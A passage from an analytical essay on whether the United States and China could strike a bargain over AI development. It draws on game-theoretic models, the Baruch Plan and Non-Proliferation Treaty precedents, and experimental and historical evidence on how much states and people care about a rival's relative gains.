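The prospects for a bargain also depend on the value of ordinary AI. If that value is low, a laggard that falls far enough behind drops out without a bargain. If it is very high, a bargain fails however large the gap between the states, because each gains too much from breaking it. This makes a bargain over AI less likely, since AI earns its developers a lot of money well before any breakthrough.

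The American lead over China is hard to place in the table because estimates of it are in months, and Stafford and Trager don't settle how to measure a discovery. They suggest that a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. Governments would in any case act on their own estimates. If Beijing thinks it is one step behind and Washington thinks it is three ahead, both would refuse the trade, even if the true gap is two.

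### Why technology can work where money fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments have a less obvious weakness. While they continue, the laggard does no research and receives no knowledge, so each discovery by the leader widens the gap and weakens the laggard's threat to race.

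Suppose the leader would stop sharing access once it was five discoveries ahead, because the laggard would then be too far behind to race. At a gap of four, the laggard can see that the leader's next discovery will end its access and leave it unable to threaten a race, so it starts racing at four. The leader expects this and sees no point in sharing access at four, so the laggard has to start racing at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the beginning, so neither side signs an agreement.

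When the leader shares technology, the gap stays at two and the laggard could still win a race about 24 per cent of the time. The leader has to keep its promise for as long as that threat remains. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and payment fails when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. When discoveries are rare, payments can last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases only payments work.

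In this framework, access to a hosted model would probably work more like money than like technology. A Chinese hospital that uses an American model over the internet learns little about how to build one, so China's ability to race would still decline. The kinds of access that the leader can most easily cut off also give the laggard the least reason to trust the deal.

### When the two sides cannot see everything

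Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can research in secret. It cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it, but in the meantime it keeps receiving the leader's technology. For some parameter values, secret research is worthwhile for the laggard, and the leader, expecting it, never agrees to share. But if the breakthrough is distant, or failures are likely or damaging, the laggard does better by complying even when nobody can check.

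In another version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This arrangement can also last, but bad luck can end it. A leader that finds nothing new for a long time runs out of discoveries to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating. In each version only one side is uncertain, whereas Washington and Beijing would both have doubts at the same time.

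In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are less optimistic about secrecy. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research. The companies race if the risk is low, only restraint is stable if it is high, and either can happen in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress for a time, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

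Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, companies don't share technology and hold back only because they fear disaster. But the company that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader waits for either safety research or its rival to draw level. The leader can lose its lead by waiting, whereas Stafford and Trager's bargain would preserve it.

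### What the model leaves out

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can do nothing to prevent its certain defeat. In their example, the breakthrough comes after 25 periods on average, and the laggard then loses 4 in every period. A real state in that position could sabotage the leader's data centres shortly before the breakthrough. Stafford and Trager list conflict and sabotage among the features to add to the model, along with more than two players and a choice between working fast and working safely.

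In the model, no research leaks from the leader to the laggard. Gan, by contrast, assumes that some of the leader's knowledge reaches a follower six months behind through the ordinary spread of ideas, even without an agreement. A laggard that already gets part of the leader's research this way has less reason to give up its own programme in exchange for the rest.

The biggest practical difficulty may be separating what the laggard receives from what it gives up. Katzke and Futerman cite a study by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is not integrated throughout a country's economy and armed forces. AI meets neither condition well. In Stafford and Trager's model, the shared discoveries are earlier steps towards the same breakthrough. Sharing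 them preserves the laggard's threat, but it also helps the laggard progress towards the breakthrough that the leader wants it to give up.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if nobody else built any. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of experts prepared for the State Department that March, proposed an international authority that would own all the uranium and run every dangerous facility. Countries could still build power stations. The authority would spread its own plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases once the authority existed.

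In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe how the financier Bernard Baruch hardened these terms before presenting them to the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union would lose its veto over punishing violators. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, with no comparable American concession at that stage. Washington could then have stopped the process after learning a Soviet secret and giving up very little. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

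The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order. It would outlaw all atomic bombs and require their owners to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Since only the United States had any, this was as one-sided as Baruch's survey. In December the American plan won ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and diplomats treated the Soviet abstention as a veto.

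The American lead during the transition gave Moscow a good reason to refuse Baruch's version. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed anyway, because it faced several other serious obstacles. Stalin was committed to building a bomb from August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. He also saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American secrets, so more generous access would probably not have persuaded him to show restraint. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Historians know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and Stalin's motives are hard to separate, since the American bomb was one reason he wanted his own so urgently.

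Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that international control might have been saved if the superpowers had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. Such equality would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. They also suggest that control might have been saved if Stalin had died in 1945, but they regard both changes as remote possibilities.

The two governments also had different beliefs about the gap. In 1944 the American science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Many officials came to expect a much longer monopoly, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that Soviet uranium was too poor. Stalin thought he could catch up. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, about four years after the first American one. By the terms of Stafford and Trager's table, the United States acted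 as if it were three discoveries ahead, and the Soviet Union as if it were one behind.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is Stafford and Trager's main example of a bargain that worked. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb, several of which could have built one, objected to a treaty that would permanently divide states into those with nuclear weapons and those without. From 1967 the superpowers revised the draft to promise these countries help with civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, though about 40 countries have the means to build them.

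The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a trade. He argues that the United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it shared nuclear technology with some countries that stayed outside. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever the United States intended, the promise was essential in getting other states to accept the treaty. Swango himself records that American allies and non-aligned states refused to join unless they received something in return.

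Many of the countries most able to build a bomb, including West Germany and Japan, also had American protection. This was more valuable to them than reactors, and Washington could threaten to withdraw it. Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that such threats stopped West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s, American pressure also helped end South Korea's plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Civilian help probably did more to win broad membership than to restrain these countries.

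The failures of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fit this reading. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. Each faced a dangerous enemy and had no protector it trusted enough to go without a bomb, and access to reactors could not make up for that.

Stafford and Trager count Ukraine among the countries that civilian help persuaded, and its case shows what can happen after a state gives up its leverage. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for reactor fuel, money and assurances from Russia and others that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded twenty years later. Ukraine had never fully controlled the warheads, so its threat to keep them was weaker than it looked, but it lost even that leverage when it handed them over.

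Civilian help has also aided weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Stafford and Trager cite three statistical studies in which countries that received nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Some of that link may exist because governments that already want a bomb have reason to ask for a reactor. One of the studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

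Suppliers responded to the Indian test by making their help conditional. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that most major suppliers then required recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and that this persuaded some countries to sign. The requirement worked because countries that refused it had few other suppliers to turn to.

The treaty differs from Stafford and Trager's model in one way that matters for AI. The leaders already had the weapon, and they mostly bargained with much weaker states. The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing and did not offer each other reactors in exchange for restraint.

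### Who would give up what in AI

Several proposals for AI contain some form of this trade. Dario Amodei wants democracies to share AI with each other and with states that accept their standards. In strategic benefit sharing, a leader offers AI services, chips or money to countries that accept its conditions. Others propose that countries build advanced AI together. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies develop human-level AI under rules set by their home government, while investors anywhere can buy shares in them.

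| Proposal | What the leader gives | What the others give | Likely effect on the American lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Chips and AI benefits for members | Common safety rules and help in denying chips to outsiders | Grows |
| Strategic benefit sharing | Services, chips or money | Limits on their own AI, or political support | Little change |
| Joint project including China | Research results and some control | Separate projects to build frontier AI | Shrinks or disappears |
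| Shares in the leading companies | Part of future profits | The price of the shares | Little change |

### A coalition that China could join later

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also use AI to defend each other and share its economic benefits. Membership would start with democracies and later open to less like-minded countries that met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. The Chinese Communist Party could find that requirement harder to accept than giving up a line of AI research.

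The order of events is also a problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei hoped that such a coalition would eventually leave its adversaries better off if they stopped competing and took a share of the benefits. The coalition would in effect widen the gap before offering the bargain. In Stafford and Trager's model, a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to accept a deal but the leader less willing to give access in return. China would have to trust the coalition to share the benefits when it no longer had much need to.

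Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan for slowing AI that starts with outside evaluators inside companies, moves on to coordination among democracies and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the same essay called for a lead over China "as large as possible". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, points out that slowing down would use up some of that lead. Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, concluded that the plan was meant "to blunt China's AI advance", though the newspaper also called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone.

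Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a different criticism, that a disaster would not stop at the coalition's borders and that a closed group will struggle to verify what outsiders do. The objection is serious if China stays close behind. If the coalition's chip controls left China years behind, the coalition would have less to verify, but China would have the strongest reason to break out.

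### Conditions for weaker states

Strategic benefit sharing is the closest of these proposals to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has the best chance with countries that were not going to build frontier AI anyway. Such a country gives up little by promising not to build it, and its hospitals and schools may gain a great deal. The leading country has little reason to worry about relative gains, as long as the recipient doesn't pass the technology to a rival.

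A leading country can demand less in return for access when other countries have alternatives. Washington and Moscow wrote the nuclear treaty together, but Washington and Beijing compete to supply AI, so a country that dislikes American conditions can download a Chinese model for free. *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* (2025) suggests that this rivalry may improve poorer countries' access to technology and their power to bargain for it. A lasting deal between the two powers would weaken their reasons to trade technology for political support. Poorer countries could therefore lose from an agreement that made the world safer, unless it also promised them access.

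China would be much harder to persuade with offers of access. Its government turned away most of the H200 chips the United States was willing to sell, so it is unlikely to give up a line of AI research to get more of them. It might do so for the best chips or the machines that make them. These would also preserve its ability to race, as Stafford and Trager's bargain requires, but American officials regard them as the access that China could most easily turn into military power.

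The two governments have managed a simpler exchange. Under a 2025 truce, Beijing guaranteed supplies of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for missiles, drones and other products, and Washington lowered tariffs, according to NDTV. Neither side had to trust the other for long, because each could reverse its concession. China's bargaining power over AI therefore comes from rare earths as well as its threat to race, and a deal that included them might hold at gaps where Stafford and Trager's would fail. But neither country gave up any technology under the truce, and resuming exports is much easier than rebuilding a research programme after years without one.

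### Joint projects and shares

A joint project would remove the race between its members if they closed their own projects, but its breakdown could shrink the leader's advantage. Suppose the United States and China created a joint laboratory with a tenth of the American chips and, to reassure China, put half of those in China. If each government then seized what was on its territory, the American advantage in computing power would fall from about 7:1 to 5:1, and China would have over a third more computing power than before. The "strategic balance" of 1946 would also have reduced the leader's advantage after a breakdown, so it reassured laggards more than leaders.

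Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint American and Chinese regulatory regime. AI research would become transparent, and many companies and countries could catch up to near the frontier, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*. The leader would thus give up both its lead and its secrets. An American government might agree if it thought the race was likely to end in catastrophe, but Trump's view in September was that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari reports.

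Joint projects are easier when one member is clearly in charge. The United States led Intelsat, a consortium that began building a global satellite network in 1964, and an American company initially held a 61 per cent share. Allies and many poorer countries joined because membership gave them satellite communications they could not have built alone. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up its own network.

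Buying shares would not require China to join anything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which sharing enough of the winner's gains removes the incentive to deploy advanced AI first. This works best if the race is mainly about money, because no dividend can compensate a state that mainly fears coercion. If the winner gained 4 per period and the loser lost 1, a transfer of 2.5 to the loser would leave each with 1.5, and neither would care who won. In Stafford and Trager's example, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4, so the loser would still be 3 worse off even if it received the winner's entire gain.

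China would also be relying on American law to protect its investment. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Beijing would expect similar treatment in a war over Taiwan, so the shares would offer China little reassurance in the crisis where it needed it most. Norway's state investment fund faces much less risk of a freeze and already owns shares in many American technology companies. But Norway is not racing to build superintelligence, so selling it more shares would increase its income without restraining anybody.

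## Evidence that states and people weigh relative gains

Any bargain over AI depends on how strongly governments react to a rival's gain. Scholars have looked for that reaction in past trade disputes and in experiments in which ordinary people judge a trade deal or play a game.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a state that turned down a deal that would have benefited it, when it had no reason to fear cheating and no powerful group at home stood to lose. Historians seldom find a case that clear. Deals that officials dismiss at once leave few records, so the well-documented cases are mostly long negotiations, and a government usually has several objections by the time one of these fails.

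Even a perfect case of a government refusing a deal would not answer Powell's objection, because a government that hates being overtaken and one that fears only what its partner may do later would both refuse. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare how they respond when the danger changes, such as when the same deal involves a different partner. The fearful government should accept if the partner is a trusted ally or if force is out of the question, while the other should still refuse.

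### Disputes between allies

Grieco tested his theory in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), a book about the Tokyo Round of world trade talks, which ended in 1979. The talks produced codes on trade barriers other than tariffs, and Grieco studied how the United States and the European Community carried them out. Institutionalists would expect the codes to work well, because the two sides were allies that dealt with each other constantly and could easily retaliate. The code on how customs officers value imports worked fairly well. But the codes on government purchasing and technical standards led to long disputes, and the Community resisted American attempts to bring telecommunications equipment under the purchasing rules. Grieco argues that this happened because the Europeans expected American companies to gain more.

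This is a demanding test because it uses allies, among whom Grieco expects k, a state's sensitivity to gaps, to be lowest. But the motive is also harder to believe among allies, since few people in Brussels can have feared that the United States would use its profits from telephone exchanges to coerce Europe. Domestic pressure could explain the resistance just as well, because European telephone monopolies bought from favoured national suppliers, which would have lost orders.

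The political scientist Michael Mastanduno studied another pair of allies, the United States and Japan, in *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991). By the late 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan's government was helping its companies overtake American ones in advanced industries. Mastanduno compared the American response in three of these industries.

The dispute over aircraft concerned the FSX, a fighter that Japan agreed in 1988 to develop with the United States from the American F-16. The Commerce Department and members of Congress objected that Japan would learn skills it could use to build airliners. In 1989 the new Bush administration reopened the deal, secured about 40 per cent of the production work for American companies and restricted the software that Japan would receive. The United States also threatened trade sanctions until Japan opened its government satellite purchases to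 foreign suppliers. But when American electronics companies asked for help to compete in high-definition television, the administration refused, largely because it disapproved of subsidising chosen industries.

Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, quote Mastanduno's conclusion that American policy showed "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior". In the television case, the rival and the years were the same as in the other two cases, but the government's economic beliefs were enough to stop it from acting. A single value of k for the United States and Japan would not have predicted all three responses.

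Liberman (1996) argues in *Trading with the Enemy* that earlier studies of this kind exaggerated their findings because they did not separate policies meant to protect security from those meant to protect prosperity. Fearon makes a similar complaint about Grieco's trade evidence. Liberman's criticism also applies to the FSX, because the Americans who objected worried mostly about Boeing's future sales.

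### Trade with future enemies

If relative gains matter because of security, they should matter most between states that expect to fight each other. In 1911 a British government committee began planning for how a war with Germany would affect trade. The Board of Trade told it that in 1910 Britain had imported £58 million of German goods for its own use, about a tenth of all its imports, and had sold Germany £37 million of British products. Yet the trade continued until the war began in 1914.

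Liberman studied this case and American trade with Japan before the Second World War and concluded that relative economic gains were not very important in either. American companies sold Japan oil and scrap iron through the 1930s while its army was fighting in China. The United States stopped exports of scrap in 1940 and oil in 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months later.

Liberman attributes this tolerance mainly to multipolarity, a world with several great powers. When alliances can shift, a state can't be confident that cutting trade with one rival will make it safer. An economic conflict could also make the rival more dangerous, as the oil embargo arguably did. The trade may still have been unwise, because Japan used American fuel and metal in its war, and a government that had cared more about relative gains might have stopped selling them earlier.

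In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), the political scientists Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield used about eighty years of data, beginning in 1905, and found that countries traded more freely with military allies than with other countries. The effect was stronger when the world was divided between two great powers. Their explanation is that trade makes a partner richer and so better armed, which helps a state if the partner is an ally and harms it if the partner is an enemy. Allies may also trade more because they have similar governments or fewer quarrels, so the data do not prove that officials reasoned this way.

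The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both expect relative gains to matter less when there are several great powers, as Snidal's argument about the number of states also implies. Liberman also predicted that security-based worries about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. That prediction has been wrong for advanced chips since October 2022, when the United States restricted their sale to China. His reasoning may still be right, because the contest to build frontier AI is much closer to a two-power contest than European politics was in 1910.

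Some governments have allowed trade with an enemy during a war. They were most willing to trade goods that the enemy would need a long time to turn into military strength, and they cut off more of this trade as the war became more threatening. A state that simply disliked its enemy's gains would have no reason to distinguish between goods this way, so the practice fits Powell's account better than a fixed k.

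### Whether a state can arm in response

A state that fears its partner's gains can also take the deal and spend part of the proceeds on defence. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, argues that realists overlooked this option. Trade leaves a state better off unless it has to spend its entire gain on arms, which happens only if the gains are divided very unequally or the partner spends a large share of its own gain on its military.

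The invented chip sale gives the United States $10 billion and China $30 billion. If the United States had to match every extra dollar China spent on arms, it would still have a net gain as long as China spent less than a third of its own gain on them. China spends about 2 per cent of its national income on its armed forces. At that rate it would spend $0.6 billion of the gain, and the United States could match this and keep $9.4 billion. China would have to gain 50 times as much as the United States before matching its spending used up the whole American gain.

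Morrow therefore concludes that concern about relative gains should not block trade, even between rivals. Morrow assumes that a state can afford to counter its partner's new strength and can do so in time. Both assumptions are reasonable for trade in cars or grain, where a rival grows slightly richer each year and then needs more years to build warships.

The argument fits AI less well for two reasons. Armed forces compete with the rest of the country for steel and money, but a company that has trained a model for civilian customers can give the army a copy at almost no cost. The military share of China's gain could therefore be large without reducing the civilian benefit. A state's response may also come too late if its rival can immediately use a new model for cyberattacks.

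Morrow's point holds for most current uses of AI, though. The United States can answer Chinese progress by using its own larger stock of chips, and a Chinese hospital that reads scans faster gives the Chinese navy no advantage that the United States would need to match. The exception is a gain so large and sudden that no amount of spending could offset it. Whether AI could produce such a gain again depends on whether a lead in AI can become a decisive advantage.

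### Experiments on trade opinion

Unlike historical studies, experiments can change one feature of a deal and hold the rest constant. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, whether they would support a trade agreement that brought small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. The other country varied at random among Russia, China, Japan and Canada. According to Yeung and Quek, support was higher for agreements with Russia or Canada than for those with China or Japan.

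Canada's place in that order is what Grieco would predict. Russia's is more surprising, because Russia had the only nuclear arsenal comparable to the American one, while Japan was an ally. The respondents seem to have had economic competition in mind more than war. Every version of the question gave the other country the larger gain, so the answers can't separate opposition to the gap from dislike of the partner. Overall, Rousseau found that people's concern with relative gains varied with their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Many followed some other rule, such as preferring an equal outcome, and some looked at relative gains when they could win something but at absolute gains when they could lose something.

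In an experiment published in 2001, Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro wrote twelve trade scenarios that differed in who gained more, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Americans' support for restricting trade was highest when a rich enemy gained more than the United States. A sizable proportion reasoned as realists say states do, though many did not.

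In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,350 Americans in December 2013. One group read about a trade policy that created jobs in both countries, another about a policy that created American jobs and destroyed jobs abroad, and a third about the reverse. Support was 69 per cent higher when the United States gained jobs. When one American lost a job so that 1,000 foreigners could gain one, only 22 per cent supported the policy.

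Respondents' average support for the policy hardly depended on whether the other country gained or lost. In the two groups where the United States gained, support averaged 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64, meaning a gap at least this large would appear 64 per cent of the time if the true difference were zero). But these averages combined opposing preferences. Respondents with a strong social dominance orientation, a general preference for hierarchy between groups, liked the policy more when it hurt the other country, while those with a weak one preferred that both countries gain. The half of the sample who had said in an earlier survey that trade helped other countries and hurt the United States also preferred the policy that hurt the other country.

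Psychologists call the extreme form of this attitude Vladimir's choice, after an Eastern European folk tale. God offers the peasant Vladimir any wish, but his neighbour Ivan will receive double, so Vladimir asks to lose an eye. In Grieco's formula, Vladimir's payoff is −1 and Ivan's is −2. The wish is therefore worth −1 + k to Vladimir, and he should make it only if k is above 1.

Mutz and Kim also found that respondents thought the United States gained more when the other country lost jobs, even though the stated American gain was the same. Some respondents who seemed to want a relative gain may therefore have thought they were choosing a larger absolute gain. Powell's objection applies to surveys as well as states, because a stated preference doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it.

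Yeung and Quek ran the most direct test. They thought a policy that destroys foreign jobs might please people who want to be ahead but trouble people who dislike causing harm, and that these reactions could cancel out. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, they surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Some respondents considered a proposal to remove import limits, which would benefit both countries, and half of them also read that the other country's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. The other respondents considered a proposal to impose limits, which would help Americans and hurt the other country, and half of them also read that the foreign losses would exceed the American gains.

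| Proposal and partner | Support without the extra information | Support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits; China gains more | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits; unnamed country gains more | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits; China loses more than Americans gain | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits; unnamed country loses more than Americans gain | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

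The drop of 0.71 for China, on a scale from 0 to 6, is about a third of a standard deviation. This effect is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). The drop for the unnamed country is less certain (p = 0.08). The two drops differ by about 0.42, with a standard error of roughly 0.26, so the sample was too small to establish that people care more about relative gains when the partner is a rival. Yeung and Quek nonetheless lean toward that conclusion.

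Learning that China would gain more made people less supportive of the deal, but their average support stayed above 3, the middle of the scale. In Grieco's formula, k was above zero for many people but usually too small for the gap to outweigh the American gain.

Support for the proposals to impose limits fell when China stood to lose more. Grieco's formula predicts the opposite, because a larger Chinese loss puts the United States further ahead. Some respondents explained that they did not want to hurt the other country so badly. The drop in support is what one would expect from people who dislike falling behind but see little value in a bigger lead, which is how Grieco describes states.

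The same design could test opinion on AI agreements. Some respondents would read about a limit that preserves the American lead, and others about an equally safe limit that lets China catch up. Comparing support for a limit that China also accepts with support for one it refuses would not be enough. If China refuses, the United States loses its lead and also gets less safety from the limit, so support could fall for either reason.

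### The AI race experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

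A player who won or tied could still lose everything if they had chosen Unsafe in any round. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent risk.

These rules reward a very small lead. The table works out the expected payoff over nine rounds against a rival who always plays Safe.

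| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every round | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe in every round | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Fernández Domingos and Han's main prediction, recorded in advance, was that people would play more safely in the 90 per cent version than in the 60 per cent version. They found practically no difference, perhaps partly because a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize at little risk even in the most dangerous version. Players' general taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

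They added the 10 per cent version later, after seeing the first results. Players chose Unsafe somewhat more often in it than in the riskier versions, by about a third of a standard deviation, according to the paper's statistical models. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.)

The findings about rivalry are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. Such findings are more likely to be flukes, because trying many comparisons will turn up some pattern by chance. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The most reliable pattern is that players copied their opponents. In one model, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

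The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) if the model omits the player's first-round choice. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players further ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. When the player had chosen Safe and the opponent Unsafe, which is how a player usually falls behind, position made almost no difference.

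The experiment therefore only weakly supports Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a laggard close behind a bitter rival will cut corners. It is stronger evidence that unsafe conduct spreads from one side to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han also compared four simple strategies mathematically. At the highest risk, only tit for tat, which starts Safe and then copies the opponent, was stable.

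None of this shows that players minded their opponent's success for its own sake. Players who fell behind lost the prize, so someone who cared only about money had good reason to catch up. The players also could not negotiate an agreement. An Unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, whereas the disasters AI agreements are meant to prevent would harm both sides.

### From individuals to governments

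People who answer a survey or play for a small prize are weak stand-ins for a government. They decide alone, within minutes, and without risking an attack if they choose badly, while a president hears from intelligence agencies and ministries that disagree. In the AI race study, 44 per cent of the participants were from South Africa and 11 per cent from Poland, neither of which is racing to build frontier AI. Students and Mechanical Turk workers also differ from the wider population, though Yeung and Quek got similar results after adjusting their sample to match the population by age, sex, education and party.

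Officials and the public may differ less than they seem to. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually responded similarly. That makes it more plausible that officials share the public's moderate dislike of gaps in gains. But it is weak evidence about decisions that officials reach together, under pressure, with secret information about what a rival can do.

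Public opinion also affects governments directly. If voters dislike a deal because China gains more, an elected leader who doesn't care about relative gains may still refuse it. Under the tests that distinguish motives, that refusal counts as a response to domestic pressure, even though the pressure comes from voters' concern about relative gains.

### Which parts of the theory hold up

Most of the evidence fits the view that how much states and people mind a rival's gain depends on what the rival could do with it. Countries have traded more freely with allies, governments at war have first cut off the goods their enemies could use soonest, and patents have flowed less across wide technological gaps when sanctions were in force. The respondents who liked a policy better when it hurt a harmless trading partner don't fit this view, and neither do the Virginians and students who worried more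 about Japan than about Russia. Grieco's critics tend to forget that some people, possibly including a few future presidents, care about rank itself.

The evidence that states demand different terms when a partner gains more is stronger than the evidence that they stay out of profitable deals for that reason. The European Community remained in the Tokyo Round codes while resisting their extension, and the United States went ahead with the FSX once it had a larger share of the work. Both cases fit Fearon's view that states can often adjust how gains are divided. Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow AI down looks more like an outright rejection, though he may also have had reasons other than relative gains.

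Liberman's cases and Gowa and Mansfield's data both support Snidal's argument that relative gains matter less when more states are involved, so the case for it is stronger than the laboratory evidence alone would suggest. This is discouraging for AI, because the effect is weakest when two powers dominate. A century of trade also can't show how a government would behave if it expected an agreement to give its rival a decisive advantage, because sellers of scrap iron and telephone exchanges didn't have to consider that possibility.
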